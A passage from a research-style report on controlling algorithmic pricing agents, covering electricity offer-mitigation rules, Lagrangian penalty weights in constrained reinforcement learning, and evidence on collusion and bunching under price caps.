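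There was no detectable drop in either market as a whole. The main estimate for New England was a reduction of $1.10 per MWh with a standard error of $0.66, which is compatible with a cut of about $2.40 or a rise of $0.20, and with anything in between. The average response at the cutoff there was therefore at most small compared with a band of up to $100. The main estimate for New York was a reduction of $0.96 with a standard error of $2.03. It is less precise, and its sign changed when Fusar Bassini and colleagues measured congestion in other ways.

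When Fusar Bassini and colleagues analysed each bidder separately, they found that some did respond. Those with a statistically significant response cut their highest offers by a median of $4–5 in New England and $9–10 in New York. The New England bidders that responded were mostly larger firms, with a median capacity of 244 megawatts, compared with 99 for all the bidders analysed.

The share of bidders who responded in New York is less clear because the paper gives two different figures. The abstract gives around 30–40 percent of the bidders analysed in each market. The detailed results support this for New England, where 24 to 26 of 74 bidders responded in the two main versions of the analysis. For New York, the body of the paper gives 8–14 percent of all 118 bidders. That range is 10 to 17 bidders, or 13–23 percent of the 75 with enough data to analyse.

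Even these shares probably overstate how many sellers the rule restrained. With 75 tests, about four would look significant by chance. The shares also include bidders who responded by raising their offers. In the main New York estimate, about a quarter of the bidders counted as responding raised their highest offers by $8.60 or more.

Fusar Bassini and colleagues conclude that mitigation is rare because the thresholds are lax. The main objection is that sellers might keep their offers low all the time because operators do not tell them when screening is active. A comparison at the cutoff would miss this deterrence. Their simulation of the New England market suggests that deterrence does not fully explain why mitigation is rare. With the existing thresholds, some offers failed the conduct test in 9.7 percent of hours, but none raised the price enough to fail the impact test.

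They also argue that a lack of market power is an unlikely explanation, since other research has found signs of it when supply is short. More recent figures leave some room for doubt. ISO New England estimates that offers above cost raised real-time prices by 5.9 percent in 2025, but that the effect was close to zero or negative from 2021 to 2023. Competition, rather than the band, may have been much of what kept offers close to cost in those years. Designers of pricing agents can test the band's effect more directly by training the same agents in the same simulated market with and without it.

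The simulation also tested stricter rules on the 2019 offers. The gain to buyers in the table is the total for the year.

| Change to the New England rules | Hours with mitigation | Average price cut in those hours, per MWh | Gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | – |
| Conduct band of $50 or 150% | 15 | $39 | $9.6 million |
| Impact limit of $50 or 150% | 5 | $23 | $1.7 million |
| Conduct $75 or 200%, impact $90 or 175% | 15 | $35 | $8.6 million |
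| No pivotal supplier test | 32 | $65 | $31.4 million |

Halving the conduct band had a larger effect than halving the impact limit. Screening every seller had the largest effect, even with the old conduct band. All the mitigated hours fell in November and December, when unusually many plants were out of service. The average price over the year changed little, falling from $31.35 to no lower than $31.07.

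These gains are rough estimates because Fusar Bassini and colleagues used reconstructed reference levels, left out start-up costs and transmission grid limits, and kept sellers' offers fixed. Some sellers would probably lower their offers to just below the new threshold. Buyers would then save less in the hours when the simulation resets those offers to the reference level, but they might also save in other hours.

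## Fixed and adaptive penalty weights during training

A linear penalty holds the price at the benchmark only if its weight is at least the marginal profit there. The designer rarely knows that figure, and it rises as sellers learn to coordinate.

The designer could train the agents with one weight, look at the final price, adjust the weight and start again, but each attempt requires a full training run. Alternatively, a program could adjust the weight during training. Almost all the evidence on this comes from outside pricing, mostly from constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent maximises its reward while keeping a separate measure, called the cost, below a limit.

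### The Lagrangian method

Under the Lagrangian method, the designer sets a permitted average excess d, which is how far prices may exceed the benchmark on average. The weight λ usually starts at zero, and the program repeats three steps:

1. Train the agent for a while with the current weight.
2. Measure the average excess, counting prices below the benchmark as zero.
3. Update the weight with the formula below.

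new λ = max(0, old λ + k × (average excess − d))

The step size k sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises while the average excess is above d and falls while the excess is below d.

In the worked example, suppose the benchmark is correct at 1.50, d is 0.05 and k is 5. The price should settle at 1.55, where marginal profit is 3.5. The table assumes the agent finds its best price after every update.

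| Updates | Weight | Price | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.900 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 1.750 | 1.725 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 2.625 | 1.638 | 0.138 |
| 3 | 3.063 | 1.594 | 0.094 |
| 4 | 3.281 | 1.572 | 0.072 |

At the start, the excess is 0.35 above the permitted level, so the first update raises the weight by 5 × 0.35 = 1.75. Each update halves the weight's remaining distance to 3.5, although the program has no information about the profit curve.

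The permitted excess, d, must be above zero, because the average excess is never negative and the weight could otherwise never fall. It must also be at least as large as the average excess that exploration causes. An agent that picks a random price between 1.50 and 2.00 in a tenth of all periods has an average excess of at least 0.025, so the weight would rise forever if d were 0.02.

Every change in the weight also makes a Q-learning agent's table out of date, because its values include penalties deducted at earlier weights. One solution is to keep separate tables for profit and excess and combine them using the current weight. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) did the equivalent with neural networks in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

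### Overshoot and damping

Real agents learn too slowly to find the best price between updates to the penalty weight. Suppose the agent in the example moves only a quarter of the way to the best price between updates. After three updates the weight has passed 3.5, but the price is still 1.71, so the weight keeps rising. It peaks at about 6.5 after nine updates. The price then drops below 1.55 and stays within a cent of the benchmark for ten updates before the weight has fallen enough for the price to recover.

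Stooke and colleagues saw such overshoot or oscillation in most of their tasks, in which simulated robots had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. This happens because the weight is a running total of past excesses. It starts to fall only once the excess is below the permitted level, and by then the weight is too high.

Their remedy, borrowed from engineering, adds two terms to the running total. A proportional term responds to the current excess, and a derivative term responds to any rise since the last measurement. In the slow-agent example, a proportional term alone already helps:

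weight = running total + 20 × (average excess − 0.05)

With the extra term, the price falls no lower than 1.51 and rises back to 1.55 without exceeding it. It settles within a cent of 1.55 after 20 updates, compared with 33 without the term.

In the robot tasks, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of step sizes. A much larger step size also removed the oscillation, but the penalty weight then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

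Damping adds settings that the designer has to choose. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that reducing the derivative setting from 1 to 0.001 in one robot task raised the violation rate from 51 to almost 100 percent. *LOCU* (2026) found that when a robot had several limits at once, as a seller with many products would, only a narrow range of settings kept its constraint costs relatively stable. Like the penalty weight, these settings have to grow with the size of the market unless the program rescales the reward.

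### Average limits and limits on every price

The Lagrangian method limits the average excess, so an agent can comply while charging some very high prices. The table compares three pricing patterns when the benchmark is 1.50.

| Prices | Average price minus benchmark | Average excess, counting low prices as zero | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 in every period | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.55 |
| 1.50 in 15 periods, then 2.30 in one | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.30 |
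| 1.35 and 1.75 in turn | 0.05 | 0.125 | 1.75 |

A hard cap of 1.55 allows only the first pattern. An average limit of 0.05 also allows the second, and the third if low prices can offset high ones. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that most guarantees for methods of this kind also allow this offsetting, so an agent that breaks its limit in every second round and is overcautious in the others can have a total violation of zero. They proved that a damped version of these methods avoids this in problems small enough to list every situation in a table.

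The agent in the worked example has no reason to alternate between prices, because its profit curve has a single peak and a steady 1.55 earns more than any mix of prices with the same average excess. Alternating can earn more if profit has a second peak, as it did for the earlier seller that could earn 4 more at 2.30 than at 1.50. Charging 2.30 once in 16 periods and 1.50 in the rest adds 0.25 to that seller's average profit, while a steady 1.55 adds only 0.19.

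The adaptive weight would produce such jumps by itself. This seller does best at 2.30 when the weight is below 5 and at 1.50 when it is above 5, so the price switches between the two as the weight crosses 5. If the designer stops training and fixes the weight just below 5, the agent charges 2.30 in every period.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem with an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible in another. Depending on the weights, the agent either avoids one of the required regions or never leaves it. The Lagrangian method meets the requirement on average by switching between such policies, none of which meets it alone. The paper's solution is to keep updating the weights after training and let the agent observe them. This guarantees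 that the requirement is met on average over the long run but still allows the switching, so it would not protect a buyer who arrives when the price is 2.30.

An agent can meet a cost limit on average and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested trained agents on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25 per episode. One method had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. Most of the other agents exceeded the limit even on average.

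A designer could instead use a separate weight for each market situation, so that low prices in quiet weeks no longer offset high ones in busy weeks. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using a neural network to set these weights makes oscillation worse, partly because a high weight can spread to similar situations that need no penalty. A hard cap is simpler if the aim is to limit every price.

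### The case against fixed weights

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine-learning researchers should stop using fixed weights for requirements that a system has to meet. Their theoretical argument is that sometimes no fixed weight gives the right solution. They prove it with a small problem:

minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2

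If ε is 0.5, the answer is x = π/6, or about 0.52. With a fixed weight c, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c × sin x. When c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. When c is above 1, the minimum is at 0, which is stricter than necessary. When c is exactly 1, both points are minima, so no value of c gives π/6. The Lagrangian method found the right answer, but only with damping.

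The seller with two profit peaks is a similar case, since no fixed weight makes it charge a steady 1.55 when the penalty starts at 1.50. But the proof does not apply to penalties on only the amount above the limit, which Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exclude from their criticism. If the penalty were c × max(0, sin x − 0.5), any c above about 1.73 would give the right answer. A linear penalty on prices above the benchmark is also of this kind, and is exact when the weight is large enough. The proof is therefore a reason not to use a fixed weight to reach a chosen excess above the benchmark, but it is not an objection to using one to hold the price at the benchmark.

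In practice, they argue, fixed weights are hard to tune. They trained a program to sort data into two classes and required its average predicted probability for one class to be at least 70 percent. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54 percent or less, and the six largest raised it to 75 percent or more. When they used the 20 values as step sizes for the Lagrangian method, 15 reached the target. Accuracy was 84 percent with the Lagrangian method and 74 percent with the fixed weight that brought the average closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search would probably have found a suitable fixed weight, but each attempt would have taken another training run. The Lagrangian method added only about 5 percent to the time for one run.

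Ramirez and colleagues also point out a difference that matters to regulators. A firm can reduce a fixed penalty weight and call it tuning, whereas raising a stated limit openly relaxes the requirement. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit a quantity with no clear threshold, and a poorly estimated competitive price is arguably such a quantity.

### Penalty methods on simulated robots

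Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) argue in *CSPO* that penalty methods need carefully tuned and often large weights, without which the agent is either too cautious or keeps breaking the limit. They also argue that the Lagrangian method reacts too late.

Their own method keeps the adaptive weight and adds a correction while the agent is over the limit:

effective weight = λ + α × violation ÷ steepness²

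Steepness measures how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the agent's policy, and α sets the strength of the correction. When the cost responds strongly, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot.

They compared CSPO with 11 other methods on nine robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. The results for two penalty methods fit their criticism. IPO, whose penalty rises steeply as the agent approaches the limit, had an average cost above the limit in eight of the nine tasks. EPO, which uses a neural network to set the penalty, stayed within the limit in eight tasks but earned less reward than CSPO in eight of the nine.

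CSPO's advantage over other adaptive methods is less clear. In a task where a robot has to reach goals without entering hazards, CSPO earned a reward of 23.8 and the plain Lagrangian method earned 21.8, both within the limit. But a Lagrangian method with a squared penalty and no adjustment for steepness earned 23.1, so most of the gain may come from the squared penalty. The damped method of Stooke and colleagues earned only 6.4 in the same task, but about 50% more than the plain method in a running task, so damping does not help in every task, at least with the settings used in this comparison.

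### Three methods in one heating system

The most direct comparison comes from simulated heating control. In *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026) trained PPO agents to keep rooms within a comfortable temperature range while using little energy. One group had a fixed penalty weight for discomfort and another had an adaptive one. A third group used projection, the counterpart of a hard cap. The program used a model of the building to predict which actions would keep the room comfortable, then replaced any other action with the nearest one that would.

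The table gives losses per step in thousandths, measured on four building and climate combinations held out from training. Total loss combines discomfort, energy cost and carbon emissions.

| Training steps | Fixed: discomfort | Adaptive: discomfort | Projection: discomfort | Fixed: total | Adaptive: total | Projection: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 0.14 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 61.4 |
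| 400,000 | 5.7 | 2.2 | 0.10 | 49.9 | 46.6 | 43.7 |
| 1.2 million | 10.1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 48.7 | 37.8 | 40.0 |
| 3 million | 21.2 | 1.6 | 0.13 | 47.1 | 28.0 | 57.2 |

Projection kept discomfort low from the start. The adaptive weight took much longer to do so but ended with the lowest total loss. The fixed penalty never kept the rooms reliably comfortable, although its weight was about four times the theoretical minimum. Chen and colleagues suspect that the agents could not attribute the penalty to a particular room because all rooms shared one reward.

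The adaptive weight started at 1 and rose throughout training, to 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because discomfort almost never fell to the permitted average. The projection agents began wasting energy after about 1.3 million steps. Chen and colleagues did not find the cause, but training may have credited the agent's original action instead of the one the program carried out. The late results are tentative because only two runs per method went beyond 400,000 steps.

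The study did not separately test projection with an inaccurate model. A price cap needs no model to predict whether an action complies, because the agent chooses the price directly. But the cap depends on a benchmark, which may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also tested controllers that planned with a building model instead of learning. On 48 new buildings, the penalty weight that had worked best on the training buildings scored 3.9 percent worse than a hard constraint. A lower weight was 7.5 percent worse on the training buildings and 379 percent worse on the new ones. The cost of keeping rooms comfortable varied between buildings, much as marginal profit varies between products. When they rescored the runs with discomfort counting for far less, a penalty beat the hard constraint by up to 28 percent, because exact compliance then cost more than it was worth.

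### Learning rivals and wrong benchmarks

Pricing programs already use adaptive weights for other purposes. *A Primal-Dual Online Learning Approach for Dynamic Pricing* (2024) uses one to meet sales requirements, and *On Dynamic Pricing with Covariates* (2021) uses one to represent the value of limited stock. Neither paper uses the weight to limit prices to a competitive benchmark.

The method is less predictable when rivals learn at the same time. Each seller's marginal profit depends on the other's price, so the weight one seller needs can keep changing as the other's weight changes. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2023) proves that when several learners share a limit, the penalty-weighted problem and the original constrained problem can have different solutions.

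An adaptive weight also makes the price follow a wrong benchmark more closely than a fixed weight does. In the worked example, where the competitive price is 1.50, a fixed weight of 3.5 gives a price of 1.55 whether the benchmark is correct at 1.50 or too low at 1.30. With a permitted excess of 0.05, an adaptive weight would rise to 5.5 when the benchmark is 1.30 and push the price down to 1.35, which is 0.15 below the competitive price. If the benchmark is 1.70, the adaptive weight falls to 1.5 and the price rises to 1.75.

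An unusually high penalty weight may mean that the benchmark is too low or that sellers are coordinating more closely. The designer cannot tell which from the weight alone.

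## Whether learning agents settle just under the threshold

When many prices bunch at or just under a threshold, the rule may be lowering prices or raising them. It is lowering them if each seller would have charged more without it. If the sellers would have charged less, the rule is raising prices, possibly because the threshold gave them a price to coordinate on.

### Kinks, notches and smooth penalties

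Economists have studied bunching mostly in income tax. At the start of a higher tax bracket, the share of each extra dollar that a person keeps drops, which puts a kink in the graph of take-home pay against earnings. Moore, in a paper on predicting the effects of tax reforms, explains that many taxpayers then do best by earning exactly the threshold amount. A notch is a threshold at which the tax bill itself jumps, so earning one more dollar can leave a person worse off.

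A linear penalty creates a kink in a pricing agent's reward, where the slope changes abruptly, and a fixed fine creates a notch, where the reward itself drops abruptly. A squared penalty creates neither, because its slope is zero at the threshold and rises gradually from there.

The difference shows up when sellers have different preferred prices. Suppose a seller with preferred price P earns K − 5 × (p − P)² for charging p, preferred prices range evenly from 1.50 to 2.10, and the threshold is 1.60. One sixth of the sellers prefer a price below the threshold, and none of the rules affects them.

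| Rule | Sellers at exactly 1.60 | Other sellers that prefer more than 1.60 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | 83% | none |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 67% | 17%, between 1.60 and 1.70 |
| Fixed fine of 0.80 | 67% | 17%, between 2.00 and 2.10 |
| Squared penalty, weight 15 | 0% | 83%, between 1.60 and 1.725 |

Under the linear penalty, a seller with preferred price P stays at 1.60 as long as its marginal profit there, 10 × (P − 1.60), is no more than 4, which holds for preferred prices up to 2.00. The fine happens to keep the same sellers at 1.60, because moving down to that price costs them less than 0.80. A seller that prefers 2.05 charges 1.65 under the linear penalty, but under the fine it pays and stays at 2.05. The fine therefore leaves no prices between 1.60 and 2.00. Under the squared penalty, each seller keeps a quarter of its excess over the threshold, so prices cluster just above 1.60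 rather than exactly at it.

The linear penalty keeps sellers at the threshold if their preferred price is up to λ ÷ 10 above it. The 10 is the rate at which marginal profit falls as the price rises. If marginal profit fell half as fast, the range would be twice as wide. Similarly, in the tax models used in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?* (Saez, 2010), bunching is proportional to how strongly people's income responds to tax rates.

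Real taxpayers bunch much less than the simple theory suggests. In US tax returns, Saez found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners, but only among the self-employed. He also found bunching where the first tax bracket begins, but none at any other kink. A simple model of tax evasion could explain the pattern among the self-employed, who have more control over the income they report than employees do.

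A pricing agent fully controls its price, so in this respect it resembles the self-employed. But it has to find the threshold by trial and error, and small differences in reward near a kink are hard to learn.

### Price ceilings as targets

The collective explanation relies on a focal point, a choice that stands out enough for people to expect each other to make it. Sellers that want to avoid competing but cannot talk to each other have trouble agreeing on a price, and a published ceiling could give them one.

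The best-known evidence comes from US credit cards in the 1980s, when many states capped interest rates. A bank charging exactly the ceiling is weak evidence of collusion, because the bank might charge more if it could. Knittel and Stango (2003), in *Price Ceilings as Focal Points for Tacit Collusion*, therefore built a statistical model to separate banks constrained by a binding ceiling from banks that colluded at a nonbinding one, above the rate they would otherwise have charged. They concluded that collusion at nonbinding ceilings was common in the early 1980s. It became harder to sustain by the end of the decade, as the market became national.

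Canadian petrol prices offer similar evidence. Giberson's *When Price Ceilings Become Price Targets* quotes the abstract of a study in the American Law and Economics Review that used weekly prices from eight eastern cities between 1999 and 2007. The study compared cities in the Atlantic provinces, which had introduced ceilings, with cities in Ontario and Quebec. Ceilings were associated with prices 1 to 1.2 cents per litre higher. The researchers suggested that the ceilings may have acted as a focal point, but they could not confirm collusion without data on individual firms. Another possible explanation is that provinces introduced ceilings because they expected prices to rise. The study used instrumental variables to account for this and still found higher prices, but that result depends on whether the variables were well chosen.

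Laboratory experiments have not found the focal-point effect reported in field studies. Engelmann and Müller argued that earlier experiments had found no effect perhaps because their conditions made collusion too hard. In *Collusion through price ceilings?* (2011), they designed markets to make the effect as likely as possible. Collusion was still as unlikely with a ceiling as without one, and the one-shot Nash price predicted behaviour fairly well. They suggested that the field studies might need reinterpreting.

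The laboratory experiment tests cause and effect more cleanly, because the experimenters decided which markets had a ceiling. The field studies cover firms that had dealt with each other for years, which no experiment reproduces. Most likely, a ceiling can help sellers who are already close to coordinating but does not create coordination by itself. The British energy tariffs just under the cap, described earlier, fit either explanation.

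Whether this carries over to software depends on the agent. A Q-learning agent treats its prices as unordered columns in a table, so it cannot recognise the last column as special or predict that its rival will. A language model can read an announced ceiling and reason about how its rival will respond to it. The plans in Garra's experiment that mentioned coordination around $1.47 did no harm, because that is the competitive price. Coordination on a published benchmark of 1.70 could do more damage.

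### Why a lower price is easier to sustain

Even without a focal point, a cap near the competitive price makes it easier for sellers to sustain the overcharge it still allows. The reason comes from repeated-game theory. Suppose both sellers in the two-firm logit market charge the same high price and each earns π per period. If one undercuts the other, it earns a larger profit d for one period, and then both charge the competitive price forever and earn 22.29 each per period.

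With a discount factor of δ, continuing to charge the high price is worth

π ÷ (1 − δ)

and undercutting is worth

d + δ × 22.29 ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging shows that undercutting does not pay if

δ ≥ (d − π) ÷ (d − 22.29)

The top of this fraction is the one-period gain from undercutting. The bottom is the profit from undercutting minus the profit during the punishment. The table gives the results for several common prices, with profits per 100 potential buyers.

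| Common price | Profit for each seller | Best undercutting price | Profit from undercutting | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | 33.75 | 1.66 | 41.18 | 0.39 |
| 1.80 | 32.66 | 1.61 | 36.36 | 0.26 |
| 1.70 | 30.42 | 1.57 | 32.14 | 0.17 |
| 1.60 | 27.25 | 1.53 | 27.78 | 0.10 |
| 1.50 | 23.42 | 1.48 | 23.44 | 0.02 |

At 1.60, a seller gains only 0.53 by undercutting, but the punishment costs it about 5 in every later period. Near the competitive price, the gain from undercutting shrinks roughly with the square of the overcharge, while the cost of punishment shrinks only in proportion to the overcharge. Halving the overcharge therefore roughly halves the patience sellers need.

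Two sellers can sustain a price of 1.60 at the same discount factor with or without the cap. The cap makes 1.60 the highest price available, so sellers too impatient to hold the joint-monopoly price can still hold the highest price they are allowed. Buyers lose from this only if the sellers would otherwise have failed to settle on any high price and competed instead.

A lack of patience rarely limits simulated agents. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses the standard discount factor of 0.95, far above every figure in the table. The theory also overestimates what less patient agents achieve. At a discount factor of 0.35, sellers could in principle sustain a price of 1.88, but the Q-learning agents of Calvano and colleagues earned only 16 percent of the possible extra profit. Whether agents reach the cap therefore depends more on how they learn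 than on how patient they are.

### Which learners reach high prices

Some learning methods provably end up near the competitive price. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) study "domination-avoiding" agents, which almost never choose an action if another would have done better in nearly every past round. When two such agents play in the logit market, the share of rounds in which both prices are within two grid steps of the competitive price approaches 100 percent.

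The proof eliminates prices one layer at a time. On a price list that runs up to 1.97, the best single-round reply to any rival price is at most about 1.68. Any higher price earns less than charging 1.68 would, whatever the rival does, so both agents eventually stop charging it. Once no rival charges more than 1.68, the best reply is at most about 1.56, and the agents stop charging prices above that too. The next limits are 1.51 and 1.49, and later ones approach 1.473. The same process eliminates low prices from below.

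Many standard methods belong to this group, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability toward actions that have earned more. A cap of 1.70 would not affect these agents in the long run, because they would settle near 1.47 with or without it.

Q-learning falls outside this group because it counts future profit as well as the current round's. Nisan and Zerah show that memory alone does not explain the difference, since an agent that runs a separate domination-avoiding learner for each remembered situation still avoids dominated prices. They also prove that having no external regret, a common guarantee in learning theory, does not rule out collusion. An agent with this guarantee does at least as well over time as it would have with the best single fixed price, apart from a per-round shortfall that shrinks toward zero. They construct two such agents that reach arbitrarily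 high prices in a logit market where buyers always buy from one of the sellers. A regulator would therefore need to know more than that a pricing program minimises regret.

Q-learning does not always lead to high prices. The 2025 review by Bichler and colleagues cites a finding that agents with enough random exploration do not collude, and notes that there is little evidence that firms use Q-learning widely. However, *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, high prices can persist among any number of Q-learning firms with any finite list of prices. It also gives a minimum probability that high prices emerge.

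Researchers also disagree about what keeps Q-learning prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of agents in the standard market, then stopped the learning and examined the finished policies. They repeated the forced price cuts of Calvano and colleagues and found the same pattern of retaliation and recovery. The cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs.

But the same thing happened when they forced an agent to *raise* its price, which a seller protecting a high price has little reason to punish. In 914 pairs, every possible starting point led back to the same price or cycle of prices, so the recovery would have followed any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each rival once it had finished learning, which raised an agent's discounted profit by an average of 17.5 percent. They think prices stay high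 because the agents stop exploring before they find such sequences.

One possible objection is that most pairs trained for a fixed 2 million steps rather than until their policies settled. In five pairs trained until they were stable, the average gain was smaller but still 10.4 percent. This is strong evidence that punishment is not what makes these policies profitable to follow. The discount factors in the earlier table describe what rational sellers could sustain, but Q-learners may reach the same prices for other reasons.

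The high prices also depended on the agents having trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different training runs without letting them relearn, the price-based collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. A new cap might disrupt a pair in a similar way by ruling out the prices the agents had settled on. Any drop below the cap could be temporary, because agents that keep learning can coordinate again.

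Newer methods can reach high prices faster. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested soft actor-critic, which uses neural networks to choose from a continuous range of prices and rewards the agent for keeping some randomness in its choices. In 100 runs of 50,000 periods, profit gain averaged about 30 percent and ranged from 10 to 60 percent. At one price change an hour, 50,000 periods would still take nearly six years.

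Two sellers choosing prices at random from the same range would have had a higher average profit gain, so the 30 percent gain alone is not evidence of coordination. Frick's better evidence comes from tests that forced agents to undercut for one period. Undercutting was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests because the rival responded with lower prices. In most of the other tests, the gain from undercutting was tiny. With three sellers, the average profit gain fell to about 25 percent.

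Frick also mentions that PPO reached profit gains above 80 percent in about 5,000 periods by charging high prices regardless of what the rival did. But in the 2026 study by Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, PPO mostly moved toward the competitive price. The algorithm's name is evidently not enough to predict the price, so a designer should test the exact program and settings a seller plans to use.

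### Learners facing a cap or penalty

In an early test, *Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) simulated Britain's 2018 electricity market with 60 companies and 1,085 generating units. One company, or a group acting as one, learned what price to offer, while the others offered power at marginal cost. The learner could offer any price up to a cap of £150 or £600 per MWh.

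With either cap, the largest group's offers clustered at the maximum and at zero. Every accepted seller receives the market price, so a seller that offers zero is almost certain to make a sale and is still paid that price. The smallest company mostly offered zero under the £150 cap, probably because it was too small to affect the price.

The market price did not bunch at the cap. Under the £150 cap, it averaged about £60–80 however much capacity the learner controlled, because an offer at the cap sets the price only when demand cannot be met without it. Under the £600 cap, the average rose to £170–220 when the learner controlled more than about 35 percent of capacity. In a further test with the largest group, the average price rose slowly as the cap increased to £190, and much faster above that.

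Kell and colleagues rewarded the learner with the average market price instead of its own profit, which made high offers more rewarding than they would be for a real company. A neural network with a limited output range can also get stuck at either end of it, so the training method may have caused some of the pile-up. Because one program controlled the whole group, the experiment cannot show whether separate learners would coordinate on a cap.

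Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) came closer to a direct test in *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*. In their version of the two-firm logit market, an online marketplace hides any seller whose price exceeds a threshold, and a hidden seller earns nothing that period. They prove that if the threshold is between cost and the competitive price, the only single-round equilibrium is for both sellers to charge exactly the threshold. If the threshold is above the competitive price, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the competitive price.

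They then let a second learning program choose the threshold to benefit buyers as much as possible, while two Q-learning sellers adapted to it. By the end of training, both sellers charged about 1.24, the lowest price that covered their cost. This fits the proof, but the sellers had only five prices to choose from, and the next was about 1.53. Any threshold between the two would have given the same result, so the experiment is weak evidence of how closely sellers approach a threshold. The sellers also didn't need to coordinate to reach this outcome, since 1.24 is below the competitive price.

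When Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' unit cost from 1 to 1.38 or 1.67 in the same experiment, the low fixed threshold left buyers with no benefit from the market. A threshold that depended on the sellers' current prices worked better, but only if its training had included random prices. However, sellers can influence such a threshold through the prices they set.

Penalty experiments are weaker tests of bunching. Garra's deduction has two kinks, where its slope jumps: one at 1.473, where damages start, and one at about 1.56, where the chance of detection starts to rise. Both kinks are weak for sellers that raise their prices together. At a steady price, the slope jumps by about 1.4 and 11 per unit of price, while each seller's marginal profit at those points is about 42 and 38. Only sellers with much less to gain from a higher price should stop at either kink. The average prices with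 the two prompts, 1.508 and 1.432, were not at either kink, but averages can hide bunching in single runs. The agents did not know the rule, so they could not have aimed for its thresholds.

Sivachandran and Paleja varied the weight of their penalty on retaliation while training the agents on invented experiences of unpunished price cuts. With two sellers, a weight of 0.05 had almost no effect, 0.10 partly reduced collusion, and 0.2 or more brought profits close to the competitive level. With three sellers, 0.2 was only partly effective and 0.5 was needed. The penalty has no price threshold for agents to settle under, but the results suggest that a weight tuned in one market can be too weak in one with more sellers.

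There appears to be no published experiment that puts a cap between the competitive and joint-monopoly prices, gives learning sellers a fine price grid and records where they settle. Such an experiment would be easy to run in the standard market. Suppose agents settle at 1.60 without a cap. A cap of 1.55 would show how closely they approach a binding limit. A cap of 1.75 would test whether the cap acts as a focal point, since a rise from 1.60 toward 1.75 would mean that the cap had raised prices. The experiment should include both language models that are given the cap in their prompts and Q-learners that have no information about it.

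### How large a gap agents leave

Even when the threshold is the best price, an agent may settle a little away from it. The simplest reason is that the agent chooses from a fixed grid of prices, which may not include the threshold. The 15 prices that Calvano and colleagues used are about 0.039 apart, and the highest one under a cap of 1.60 is 1.583. With the five prices in the marketplace experiment, a cap of 1.50 would leave 1.24 as the highest price, and that gap of 0.26 could easily be mistaken for the effect of competition.

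The grid also affects how high prices go without any rule. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, keeping the price range and training time fixed, the collusion index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. Part of this fall may have occurred because the agents learned too little. With 200 prices, each agent's table has 8 million cells, four times the number of training steps, so most cells kept their starting values. A cap shrinks the table. A limit of 1.60 leaves five of the 15 prices and cuts the table from 3,375 cells to 125. Agents might then coordinate more reliably on the highest price left, or explore enough to discover that undercutting pays.

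Exploration lowers the average price under a hard cap, because an agent can only explore downward from the cap. If an agent charges 1.583 in 90 percent of periods and otherwise picks one of the five allowed prices at random, its average price is 1.575. This part of the gap between the average price and the cap disappears when exploration stops. Soft actor-critic keeps some randomness throughout training, so its prices stay spread out below the cap until someone turns the randomness off.

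When the agent can cross the threshold, the gap depends on what crossing costs. Take the worked example with a preferred price of 1.90 and a threshold of 1.60, and suppose that the price charged varies randomly around the price the agent aims for. Under a fixed fine F, the best aim satisfies

10 × (1.90 − aim) = F × density of the noise at the threshold

The left side is the profit from aiming slightly higher, and the right side is the resulting increase in the expected fine. For a linear penalty with weight λ, the right side becomes λ times the chance of crossing the threshold. The table gives the best aim when the noise follows a normal distribution.

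| Rule | No noise | Standard deviation 0.02 | Standard deviation 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine of 0.80 | 1.600 | 1.565 | 1.546 |
| Linear penalty, weight 8 | 1.600 | 1.594 | 1.586 |
| Linear penalty, weight 4 | 1.600 | 1.612 | 1.625 |
| Squared penalty, weight 15 | 1.675 | 1.675 | 1.674 |

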